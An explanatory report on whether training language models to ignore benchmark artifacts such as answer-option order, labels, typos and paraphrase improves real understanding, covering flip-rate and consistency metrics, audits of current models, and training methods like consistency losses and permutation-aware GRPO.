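# Does training a model to ignore known test artifacts improve its understanding or hide its fragility?

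## What the artifacts are, how they are trained away, and what could result

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice because a computer can mark those without judging prose. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best-known benchmarks, has nearly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, each with four options. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled those options, and each of the ten models they tested missed some questions it had previously answered correctly.

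Option order is an evaluation artifact, a feature of a test's presentation that affects the score though it should not affect the answer. Layout and the choice of labels (A, B, C or 1, 2, 3) are others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adopts psychologists' definition of construct validity, which a test has if it measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Artifacts reduce construct validity because part of the score then reflects the test's presentation.

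A developer who knows about an artifact can train the model until the artifact no longer affects its score. What else the training changes is disputed. The model may now rely more on the content of the questions, in which case its other weaknesses should shrink too, or it may have learned only to cope with one known test.

### One question in five forms

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented patient whose CT scan shows an inflamed appendix. The paper's question appears below with the paper's reordered and relabelled versions, followed by a paraphrase and an open question on the same case.

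| Form | What the model reads | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | CT shows an inflamed appendix. What is the most likely diagnosis? A: appendicitis; B: cholecystitis; C: pancreatitis; D: diverticulitis | A |
| Reordered | Same question. A: pancreatitis; B: diverticulitis; C: appendicitis; D: cholecystitis | C |
| Relabelled | Same question. 1: appendicitis; 2: cholecystitis; 3: pancreatitis; 4: diverticulitis | 1 |
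| Paraphrased | Imaging reveals inflammation of the appendix. Which condition does the patient most probably have? (original options) | A |
| Open | Original question, no options | "Appendicitis" |

Each new version comes from a perturbation, a change that a tester makes to an input to see whether the output changes. All four perturbations are also answer-preserving edits, meaning they leave the correct answer unchanged. A model shows invariance when it gives the same answer before and after such an edit. If the tester instead rewrites the scan to show an inflamed gallbladder, the correct answer becomes cholecystitis. This is an answer-changing edit, and a good model must respond to it.

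Appendicitis is the correct answer because of the scan, and none of the four edits changes the scan. Reordering and relabelling change only the options' positions and labels, so Gupta and colleagues expect a true expert to score the same on every shuffled copy of a test. The paraphrase keeps the same answer as long as it describes the same finding and asks for the same thing. The open version keeps it because appendicitis is the most likely diagnosis overall, not just among the four options. A question like "Which of these animals is the heaviest?" has no open version because its answer depends on which animals are listed.

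Edits that look harmless sometimes change the answer. Reordering the options breaks any question with an option like "both A and B". Replacing words with synonyms is riskier. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace words in MMLU questions. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of any theory. The synonym edits lowered models' accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, compared with 1.64 for changes to sentence structure, and some of that difference may reflect damaged questions rather than fragile models.

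Conversely, an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing the correct label. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) replaced words in voice-assistant requests with words that sound similar but mean something else, as faulty speech recognition would. They kept the labels because the user still wants the same thing. So someone has to judge from the task whether an edit preserves the answer.

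### Measuring steadiness

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes after an edit. Du and colleagues, who call it the reversal rate, compute it as

F = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ π(ŷ′ᵢ)]

where N is the number of questions, ŷᵢ the model's answer to question i in its original form, ŷ′ᵢ the answer to the edited form, and 1[…] equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The map π translates each new label back to the original option. In the reordered appendicitis question, π sends C to A. Without it, a model that was right both times would count as having flipped, and a model that always wrote "A" would look perfectly steady.

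Some models change their answers even when the question stays the same. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) therefore compares flips with a re-send rate, the share of answers that change when the tester submits the same request again. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) instead removed the sampling noise by setting the models to always give their most probable output.

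When a question has more than two versions, Kamal and colleagues measure agreement as the number of versions that received the most common answer, divided by the total number of versions. If four of five versions yield "appendicitis", agreement is 0.8. The lowest possible value depends on the number of versions and answer options. With four options, it is 0.25 for four versions but 0.5 for two, so agreement figures from studies with different set-ups are not directly comparable.

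Other studies measure accuracy rather than looking at single answers. A template is a fixed wording and layout into which a program inserts each question's content. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines the performance spread as the score with the best template minus the score with the worst. Adding templates can widen this gap but never narrow it, so a spread over ten templates is a lower bound on the spread over all plausible ones.

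None of these numbers measures correctness. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, with the answer options in two different orders. The first model gets the same 60 questions right in both orders and repeats its wrong answers on the rest. The second gets 80 right in each order, but 15 of those are right only in the first order and 15 others only in the second. It repeats its wrong answers on the remaining five. The third gives the same wrong answer to each question in both orders. For the patient above, it answers "pancreatitis" wherever that option appears.

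| Imaginary model | Right, original order | Right, new order | Right in both | Flip rate | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| Unsteady | 80 | 80 | 65 | 30% | 0 |
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The accuracy gap is zero for all three models, so it doesn't reveal the second model's flips. The flip rate does, but it ranks a model that is always wrong above the model with the most right answers. Gupta and colleagues count only questions that a model gets right in both versions, which ranks the three sensibly, at 65, 60 and 0. Accuracy can hide flips in real models too. When Du and colleagues reordered the options for Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, its accuracy moved by 0.2 percentage points while 10.3% of its answers changed.

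Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that testers can run invariance tests on unlabeled questions, which saves the work of labeling, because the test compares the model only with itself. The model that always answers "pancreatitis" passes for the same reason. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this kind of invariance formally. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, such as option order, and X(z) the input as it would be with Z set to z. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, a condition that any constant function satisfies.

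### Three ways to train an artifact away

Models rely on irrelevant features partly because those features helped them answer correctly in training. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine it. For example, if the correct answer was option C in 40% of a model's practice questions, favoring C would have raised its score in practice but would lower it on a test that distributes correct answers evenly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

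The simplest remedy is targeted augmentation, which adds training examples altered in the way a known test alters them, with the answer unchanged. The developer repeats each multiple-choice practice question with its options in different orders, so that the right option appears in every position equally often and position no longer predicts it, then trains the model as usual. Qiang and colleagues object that this treats the versions as unrelated examples. A model that became certain of the right answer on every version would also be consistent, but without that certainty, nothing in the training ties its answer on one version to its answer on another.

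A consistency loss supplies the tie. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and a consistency loss adds to it a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for two versions of the same question. Qiang and colleagues proposed the following form, which Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, later compared with simpler methods:

L = λ₁·CE(p, y) + λ₂·CE(q, y) + λ₃·JS(p, q)

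Here p is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs for the original version, q the distribution for the edited version, and y the correct answer. CE is cross-entropy. For a single answer it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y, so it is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows without limit as that probability falls. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie:

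JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The distribution m is the midpoint between p and q. JS is zero when p and q are identical, and it does not depend on their order. The developer chooses the weights λ. With more than two templates, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) applies cross-entropy to every template and averages the divergence over all pairs.

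In an example with two options, the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 in the original version and 0.6 in the edited one. The cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.51, and the divergence is 0.06. If both probabilities were 0.1, the divergence would be zero, and only the cross-entropies, now 2.30 each, would penalize the model for being wrong. The divergence term can also favor a worse model. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.6 brings the divergence to zero but raises the total cross-entropy from 0.62 to 1.02. With λ₁ and λ₂ at one, any λ₃ above about 6.4 gives this worse model a better score than the first. Raising both probabilities to 0.9 would score better than either, but only if the model can learn how to do it.

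Some methods train without correct answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as training a model to give similar outputs for related inputs, with no labelled targets. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the model's own majority answer as the target, so when the majority is wrong, training pulls a correct minority towards it. The same paper reports that an earlier method of this type raised consistency but lowered overall performance. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels but still holds one of the two outputs fixed while adjusting the other, to keep the model from drifting towards equal probabilities for everything.

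A consistency loss is difficult to apply to option order because reordering the options can move the right answer from A to C, so two correct outputs can differ. The developer has to match options by content before comparing outputs, or use only edits that don't change the expected output, as Sadrieh and Štefánik did by choosing templates that share a label.

The remaining approach is to build a system in which order has no effect on the computation. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, whose method Gupta and colleagues summarise, do this by setting the attention between options to zero. Attention is the mechanism through which a model's processing of one word draws on other words. A cruder method is to sort the options before the model reads them. The release code of Clef, one of the models in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, does this, and the paper calls Clef's steadiness under reordering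 "hollow" for that reason. The user gets the same answer whatever order the options started in, but this is no evidence about how the network itself handles order. The protection also covers only reordering. If the sort were alphabetical, replacing a word with a synonym could move an option to a new place, and the answer could again depend on order.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer has trained a model on reordered questions and its flip rate under reordering has dropped. Four things may have happened, and each leaves different evidence.

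| Outcome | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| General repair: training on one perturbation also helps with different kinds | Flips also fall under relabelling, paraphrase or new layouts |
| Narrow repair: only the trained kind improves | Flips fall on new orders and stay put elsewhere |
| Relocation: removing one weakness makes another worse | Flips fall on new orders and rise under, say, relabelling |
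| Over-invariance: the model also ignores edits that change the correct answer | The scan now shows an inflamed gallbladder and the model answers "appendicitis" more often than it did before training |

All of this depends on held-out perturbations, which are used in testing but never in training. The weaker test uses new cases of a kind the model was trained on. For example, four answer options have 24 possible orders, so a model trained on six of them can be tested on the other 18. Success there rules out mere memory for particular orders, but only a different kind of perturbation can separate general from narrow repair. The tester also needs scores from before the training, because without them a weakness that was always there looks like relocation. Finally, the tester needs a comparison model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Sadrieh and Štefánik included one to check that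 extra training alone did not explain their gains.

Repair can't be both general and narrow for the same held-out kind of shortcut or perturbation, though a model can improve on labels and not on paraphrases. Other outcomes can occur together. Training neutralises a set of shortcuts or perturbations, called its coverage, and the model can still use any shortcut outside that set. Once position stops predicting the answer, for example, a model may rely more on the length of the options, which is both narrow repair and relocation. Over-invariance can accompany any of the other outcomes, including general repair. A model that took less account of the whole question would flip less under every edit, whether or not the edit changed the correct answer, and this would look like a success in a study that measured only flips.

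Answer-changing tests also need care. Ribeiro and colleagues change England to Turkey in one of two duplicate questions about England's population, after which a model should stop calling them duplicates. Du and colleagues replace the correct option with "none of the above", in the same position, which tests whether a model recognises that the original answer is missing. This test cannot detect a model that would still choose the old answer, because that answer is no longer an option, and a model that had memorised the correct letter would pass.

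### A testable sense of "understanding"

In this report, a model understands a question to the extent that its answer depends on what determines the correct answer and on nothing else. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) splits the same idea into two quantities. Sensitivity is how much the model responds correctly when the right answer changes, and brittleness is how much it responds wrongly to changes that don't affect the right answer.

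In one problem used by Stolfo and colleagues, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, and the model must say how many he will have. The answer should still be 25 if the story changes but the sum doesn't, or if Mark has 10 trees and plants 15 more. A model that gets the version with 10 and 15 wrong is reacting to the particular numbers, perhaps because some are more familiar from its training data. If Mark has 12 trees and plants 14 more, the answer should change to 26. Among models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, they found that larger ones tended to be more sensitive to changes that affect the answer, but not necessarily more robust to changes that don't.

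The definition has some support in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes accounts on which mechanics who understand engines can anticipate whether and how changing one part will affect others. The definition also fits language-processing research, which has mostly treated understanding as a matter of behaviour on tasks, according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026).

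A behavioural definition of understanding leaves open what else understanding might require. Some philosophers think it requires being able to explain the subject, having a connected body of knowledge about it, or having grasped it through a reliable process rather than luck. Others doubt that text alone can carry meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that doubt to John Searle's Chinese Room and to Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols must eventually connect to perception or action.

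Passing these tests also doesn't show how a model is organised internally. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. With a large enough table, it would pass every test described here. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from studies of models' inner workings that language models are not entirely lookup tables. They find compact mechanisms that unify many facts alongside shallow rules of thumb, so a single model may use a unifying mechanism to answer one question and a rule of thumb to answer the next.

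It is hard to test whether training has improved a model only on the artifacts it targeted. Stolfo and colleagues concede that nobody can list every possible rewording of a problem, and that in practice testers measure brittleness on a subset of them. Training that targets the same subset will improve the score even if it improves nothing else.

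## Surveys of current models: which artifacts still change the answers

Audits test existing models without further training, to measure which artifacts still change answers after whatever developers have done about the problem. In a July 2026 audit, Kamal and colleagues tested four model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of factual multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, and three sets of opinion questions, such as items from the World Values Survey. The table gives the average agreement between answers to different versions of the same question.

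| Edit | Factual questions | Opinion questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| Labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

### Option order

The option-order figure may exaggerate the problem. Kamal and colleagues say they translated substituted labels back to the original letters, but not whether they did the same for reordered options. If they compared raw letters, they counted some consistent answers as changed. With four options, agreement on a question can't fall below 0.25, so an average of 0.485 means answers changed on at least 68% of the factual questions.

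That is far more than another audit found. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models that accept both images and text. Each model saw every multiple-choice question with its options in six different orders, and a question counted as a flip if the model didn't choose the same option all six times. Only the smallest model, a Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), flipped on more than 68% of questions. The average was 36%, but the leading commercial models flipped less often, with 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7. Kamal and colleagues name no model versions, so they may have tested only small models. But until it is clear how they scored reordered answers, 0.407 is a poor estimate of the effect.

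Models sometimes change their answers even when the options stay in the same order. Paruchuri and colleagues saw this when they sent two Gemini models the same unchanged question six times. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, they estimate that reordering accounted for 51–75% of the flip rate.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports lower rates on the American law-school admission test. Leading models changed 0.5–6.2% of their answers when the original order was shuffled, and small models changed 25–30%. Testing two orders rather than six gives a model fewer chances to change its answer, which may explain part of the difference. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy barely changed, and the paper concludes that the small models were answering partly at random rather than favoring particular positions.

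Position bias, a preference for answers in certain positions, is only one possible cause of flips, and it is hard to detect in strong models. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran every possible answer order for questions from five MMLU subjects, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Across 24,000 requests, the bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was roughly 60–95%. A model that gets 98 of 100 questions right in every order picks the correct option wherever it appears, so a preference could show on only the other two questions. Tamba therefore reads the absence of a signal in leading models on MMLU as "not measurable, not unbiased". The same caution applies to the law-school test, where GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each scored 98.7% on the official questions.

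*ABCD* (2026) found that many models score highest on MMLU-Pro when the answer options are in their original order, and that small changes in position lower scores substantially. The paper attributes this to position bias, but training on the questions in their published order would produce the same pattern.

### Typos, layout and wording

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured lost accuracy instead of changed answers, and did not reorder options. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: word-level edits (such as typos, deleted common words and words run together), padding around the prompt (spaces, quotation marks or blank lines), added context (such as personas and emotional phrases), and paraphrases. For each type of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging edit, averaged over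 the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
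| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, and ordinary typos do less damage. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about two points. Letting it reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy but only slightly reduced its sensitivity to edits. Its average drop across the three most damaging word-level edits shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38. The edits also affected models so unevenly that a single edit changed the ranking of the six openly available models in 63% of cases.

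Larger models are not reliably more stable. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared ten models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters and found that the gap between a model's best and worst prompt did not shrink with size. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced words, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This is partly a floor effect, because Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would achieve, and so had almost no accuracy to lose. On a reading-comprehension test and a clinical one, larger models tended to lose less.

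### Do the weaknesses go together?

If models that are stable under one kind of edit are also stable under others, the weaknesses may share a cause, such as uncertainty. Suppose a model gives appendicitis a probability of 0.45 and cholecystitis 0.40. Any edit that shifts 0.03 from the first to the second, whether a typo or a new option order, changes the answer. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the same shift would change nothing. Training that made the model more confident in correct answers would then be a general repair, because it should protect against many kinds of edit at once.

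If a model's weaknesses to different test artifacts have separate causes, training away one should leave the others in place. For example, a model might favor option A because of the practice questions it was trained on, and stumble over typos because misspelled words are split into unfamiliar tokens. A model with one of these weaknesses need not have the other.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue for a shared cause. They gave nine models questions from six datasets in 24 presentations, which varied the wording, the worked examples, the stray characters and the randomness of the model's output. A question counted as stable only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in stability, and the different perturbations acted largely like interchangeable noise. But much of that 92.4% probably reflects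 the difference between easy and hard tasks, because the datasets range from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science. Models with similar accuracy could still differ in stability. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss were one point apart in accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was stable on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%.

A more direct test would correlate models' stability under one kind of edit with their stability under another. Neither Kamal and colleagues nor Romanou and colleagues report that correlation in their main results. Kamal and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a single trait of a model, because the effect of each edit varied from model to model. But the effects could vary in this way even if one model were more stable than another under every edit, as long as the gap between them were larger for some edits than for others.

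A rough calculation from the published *Brittlebench* table gives rank correlations between pairs of columns of −0.48 to 0.38, and with only eight models, none is distinguishable from zero. GPT-5, for example, lost the least to padding and the most to paraphrase. Paruchuri and colleagues shuffled answer options, passages of evidence, retrieved documents, images, and mixtures of text and images. In their flip rates, a model's rank on option order correlates with its rank on the other four at between 0.55 and 0.97. All five edits are reorderings, though. The models also range from tiny to leading commercial ones, so the correlations may mainly show that weak models are unsteady at everything. The pattern is less consistent among the strongest models. ChatGPT 5.5 changed the fewest answers when options were reordered, but it changed 26% when documents were reordered, compared with 8% for Gemini-Pro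 3.1.

Two audits of other kinds of system do report that weaknesses to different perturbations are correlated. *Reward Auditor* (2025) examined reward models, which score other models' answers, and found that those vulnerable to one group of perturbations tended to be vulnerable to another, though how strongly varied by subject. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on multi-step tasks with tools, corrupting the request, the procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of the tools. After removing overall differences between models, they found an average correlation of 0.39 between corruptions that differed in both place and kind. When one corruption lowered performance on a task, others therefore tended to lower it too. Yet the models' rankings for steadiness on one of the two benchmarks used were almost independent of their rankings on the other.

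These results are consistent with a shared cause, how well a model understands a particular task, plus other causes specific to each edit. If so, training on reordered questions would help with other edits only as far as it improved the model's understanding of the task. The correlations can't confirm this, because two weaknesses may share a cause that the training doesn't affect.

### How much comes from the scoring

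*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Some scoring programs search the output for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer: B". Others ignore the written answer and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. If a template leads the model to open with "The diagnosis is" instead of a letter, either method can mark a correct answer wrong.

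Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, then had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one. With the judge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates on a set of school science questions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four openly available models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge, so the problem was rigid marking rules, not automatic marking in general. *Brittlebench* also found that paraphrasing lowered scores only slightly for seven of its eight models.

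Their own data also contain evidence against the broader conclusion. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers. Human markers checked 50 questions per benchmark and found that correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues regard this as minimal variation, but correctness depended on the template for about a quarter of the questions overall and nearly half of those from GPQA, and average accuracy can hide these changes.

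Hua and colleagues did not test option order, where rigid scoring is a weaker explanation for changed answers. A model that picks appendicitis in one order and pancreatitis in another has given two different diagnoses. Paruchuri and colleagues also used a judge, for free-form answers to questions with shuffled text and images. Judging by meaning lowered the measured flip rate by 10 to 90 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, which supports Hua and colleagues' complaint about literal comparison. The remaining flip rate averaged 50% and was lowest for ChatGPT 5.5, at 24%. In a check with Gemini models, however, the judge's flip rates were 5 to 11 points higher than those from a direct comparison with the known answers. If the judge overcounted ChatGPT 5.5's flips by the same amount, the model's flip rate would still be at least 13%, though some of those flips could be ordinary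 run-to-run variation.

Results for reading comprehension are similar. When Kostić and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, the models lost an average of 4.2 points under exact matching, but 1.8 under a measure that credits answers with similar meaning. Strict scoring therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent loss.

A model used as a judge may also introduce artifacts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models grading on a five-point scale favor certain positions in the list of scores, and that these positions differ between judges. A constant bias would affect every template alike, so it doesn't overturn Hua and colleagues' result, but the differences between judges make figures from studies that used different ones harder to compare.

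### Why a survey cannot show how a model became stable

Qwen models were the steadiest under reordering in Kamal and colleagues' audit and among the steadiest at classifying sentiment in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They may know the material better, or their developer may have given them more practice with varied multiple-choice questions, and we can't tell which from these results.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers often use what they know about a benchmark's tasks to choose training data. This distorts comparisons because some models have had more practice at the type of task than others. Choosing data this way differs from leaking the test questions, and the paper does not treat it as malpractice.

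To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model, meaning they train it a little further, on the same task-relevant examples before comparing scores. Newer models had seemed to get more accuracy on MMLU than older ones from the same amount of computing power. After fine-tuning, the researchers found that old and new models followed the same trend.

The confound also weakens the argument that stability simply follows from mastery. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that leaked questions are unlikely to explain their result, because a model is unlikely to have memorised all 24 presentations. But practice on the type of task could raise both accuracy and stability without any memorised questions.

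Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted accuracy, but a tester could use the same method for stability by training every model on the same reordered questions. If the other families then caught up with Qwen, its earlier lead probably came from practice. The tester still wouldn't know whether that practice had also made Qwen steadier under typos or new labels, because they would have no copy of Qwen from before its developer's training.

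## Experiments on option order: trained and built-in invariance

Fine-tuning experiments have a copy of the model from before the training, which audits lack. Option order is a convenient artifact to train away because a program can generate every order of a question's options, and reordering them almost never changes the correct answer.

### Position bias and label bias

When a tester shuffles the options under fixed letters, each option that moves changes both its position and its letter. A model that then changes its answer may have position bias or label bias, a preference for certain letters wherever they appear. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the position or the letter alone. The table shows how two simple hypothetical models would answer a two-option version of the appendicitis question.

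| Change | Options as listed | Model that picks the first option | Model that picks "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A: appendicitis; B: cholecystitis | appendicitis | appendicitis |
| Usual shuffle | A: cholecystitis; B: appendicitis | cholecystitis | cholecystitis |
| Order only | B: cholecystitis; A: appendicitis | cholecystitis | appendicitis |
| Labels only | B: appendicitis; A: cholecystitis | appendicitis | cholecystitis |

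The usual shuffle flips both models, so a fall in flips under that shuffle doesn't reveal which bias the training reduced.

### Averaging over orders

The simplest correction leaves the model alone. The tester asks the question in every possible order and averages the probabilities that each option receives:

P̄(o) = (1/n!) Σ P(o | Q, π)

Here o is an option, Q the question, n the number of options, and the sum runs over all n! orders π. Suppose a model gives appendicitis a probability of 0.8 when it is the first of two options and 0.4 when it is the second. The tester runs both orders whichever one the user submits, so the average is always 0.6 and appendicitis is chosen. But the network hasn't changed, and if someone asks it only once, with appendicitis second, it will still choose the other diagnosis.

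*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) averaged over option orders for three small models on four datasets. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. The exception was Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%.

Averaging over every order takes a lot of compute, since a question with eight options has 40,320 orders. Using only rotations of the list takes less but, as Egressy and Stühmer (2025) note in *Set-LLM*, does not guarantee the same answer for every order. Calibration, which also takes less compute, estimates a model's general preference for each letter and divides it out. In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026) prove that two standard calibration methods cannot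 make an order-sensitive model insensitive to order. They add a small network that rearranges the options into an order that suits the language model. As with sorting, the answer then no longer depends on the original order, but the language model keeps its position bias.

Guda and colleagues also used the variation between orders as a training loss, which can be computed without the correct answers. A model could minimise this loss by giving every option the same probability, so they added a term that penalises uncertainty. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on the others. The variation fell in all eight runs, by 32–86% on average. The run with the largest fall, Llama 3.2 3B trained on one set of science questions, also lost 8.5% of its accuracy on the other datasets.

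### Reinforcement learning across orders

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several answers to one prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a question with its options in several orders and put all the answers into one group. For four options they use five orders: the four rotations, which put each option in each position once, and the reverse of the original.

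The model answers each version eight times, which gives 40 answers per question. Apart from small terms for length and format, an answer's reward is

r = r_acc + λ·r_con

where r_acc is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, r_con is +1 if the answer matches the single most common choice among the 40 and −1 otherwise, and λ is normally 1. Suppose the model is right all eight times in four of the orders and wrong all eight times in the fifth. Ordinary GRPO compares answers only within one order, where all eight have the same reward, so it learns nothing from this question. In the pooled group, the 32 correct answers score 2 and the eight wrong ones −2. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation 1.6, so each correct answer gets a weight of (2 − 1.2)/1.6 = 0.5 and each wrong one a weight of −2. Training then pushes the model away from its answer in the fifth order.

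When the most common choice is wrong, the same formula doesn't favor the correct answer. An answer that matches the most common choice scores −1 + 1 = 0, and a correct answer in the minority scores 1 − 1 = 0. With λ at 2, the training would favor the wrong answer. Doubling λ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the three multiple-choice tests.

Zheng and colleagues trained that model and two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They used MMLU practice questions for multiple choice and pairs of chatbot replies for judging which of two replies is better, keeping only items on which the untrained Llama changed its answer when the order changed. They then tested the multiple-choice models on all 24 orders of each question's options in ARC-Challenge, GPQA and TinyMMLU, a small sample of MMLU. They measured consistency, the agreement among a model's answers across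 those orders, as Kamal and colleagues did.

The paper's main comparison overstates the method's benefit for Llama, because it compares an untrained model that answers immediately with a trained model that reasons first. The paper also gives results for the untrained Llama with reasoning, which are a fairer baseline. Each cell shows accuracy, then consistency, in percent.

| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | TinyMMLU |
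|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, immediate answer | 73.0 / 82.5 | 27.3 / 40.0 | 54.2 / 68.9 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 84.6 / 84.2 | 24.5 / 53.9 | 62.4 / 74.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 89.0 / 92.1 | 29.5 / 55.6 | 67.3 / 77.9 |
| GRPO across orders, with reasoning | 89.3 / 92.9 | 32.1 / 57.2 | 67.9 / 81.9 |

On GPQA, the gain in consistency shrinks from 17.2 points to 3.3 when both models reason before answering. Ordinary GRPO also trained on the reordered questions but treated each as a separate item, which makes it a form of targeted augmentation. If its reported scores also come from answers with reasoning, as the paper's sample outputs suggest, it accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain in consistency and four-fifths of the gain in accuracy, and comparing answers across orders accounts for the rest. No model was trained only on the questions in their original order, so the experiment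 can't separate the effect of reordering from that of extra training.

Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA rose from 40.4% to 54.1%, and its consistency rose from 59.9% to 75.1%. The paper gives no second untrained baseline for the Qwen models, so reasoning may explain part of those gains too.

### Set-based prompting

None of this training eliminated order sensitivity. Guaranteeing that order has no effect requires changing how the model reads the options. Language models get information about order from a position number attached to each token (a word or piece of a word) and from a rule that lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Set-based prompting, the method of McIlroy-Young and colleagues, removes both cues by starting every option from the same position number and preventing tokens in one option from drawing on those in another.

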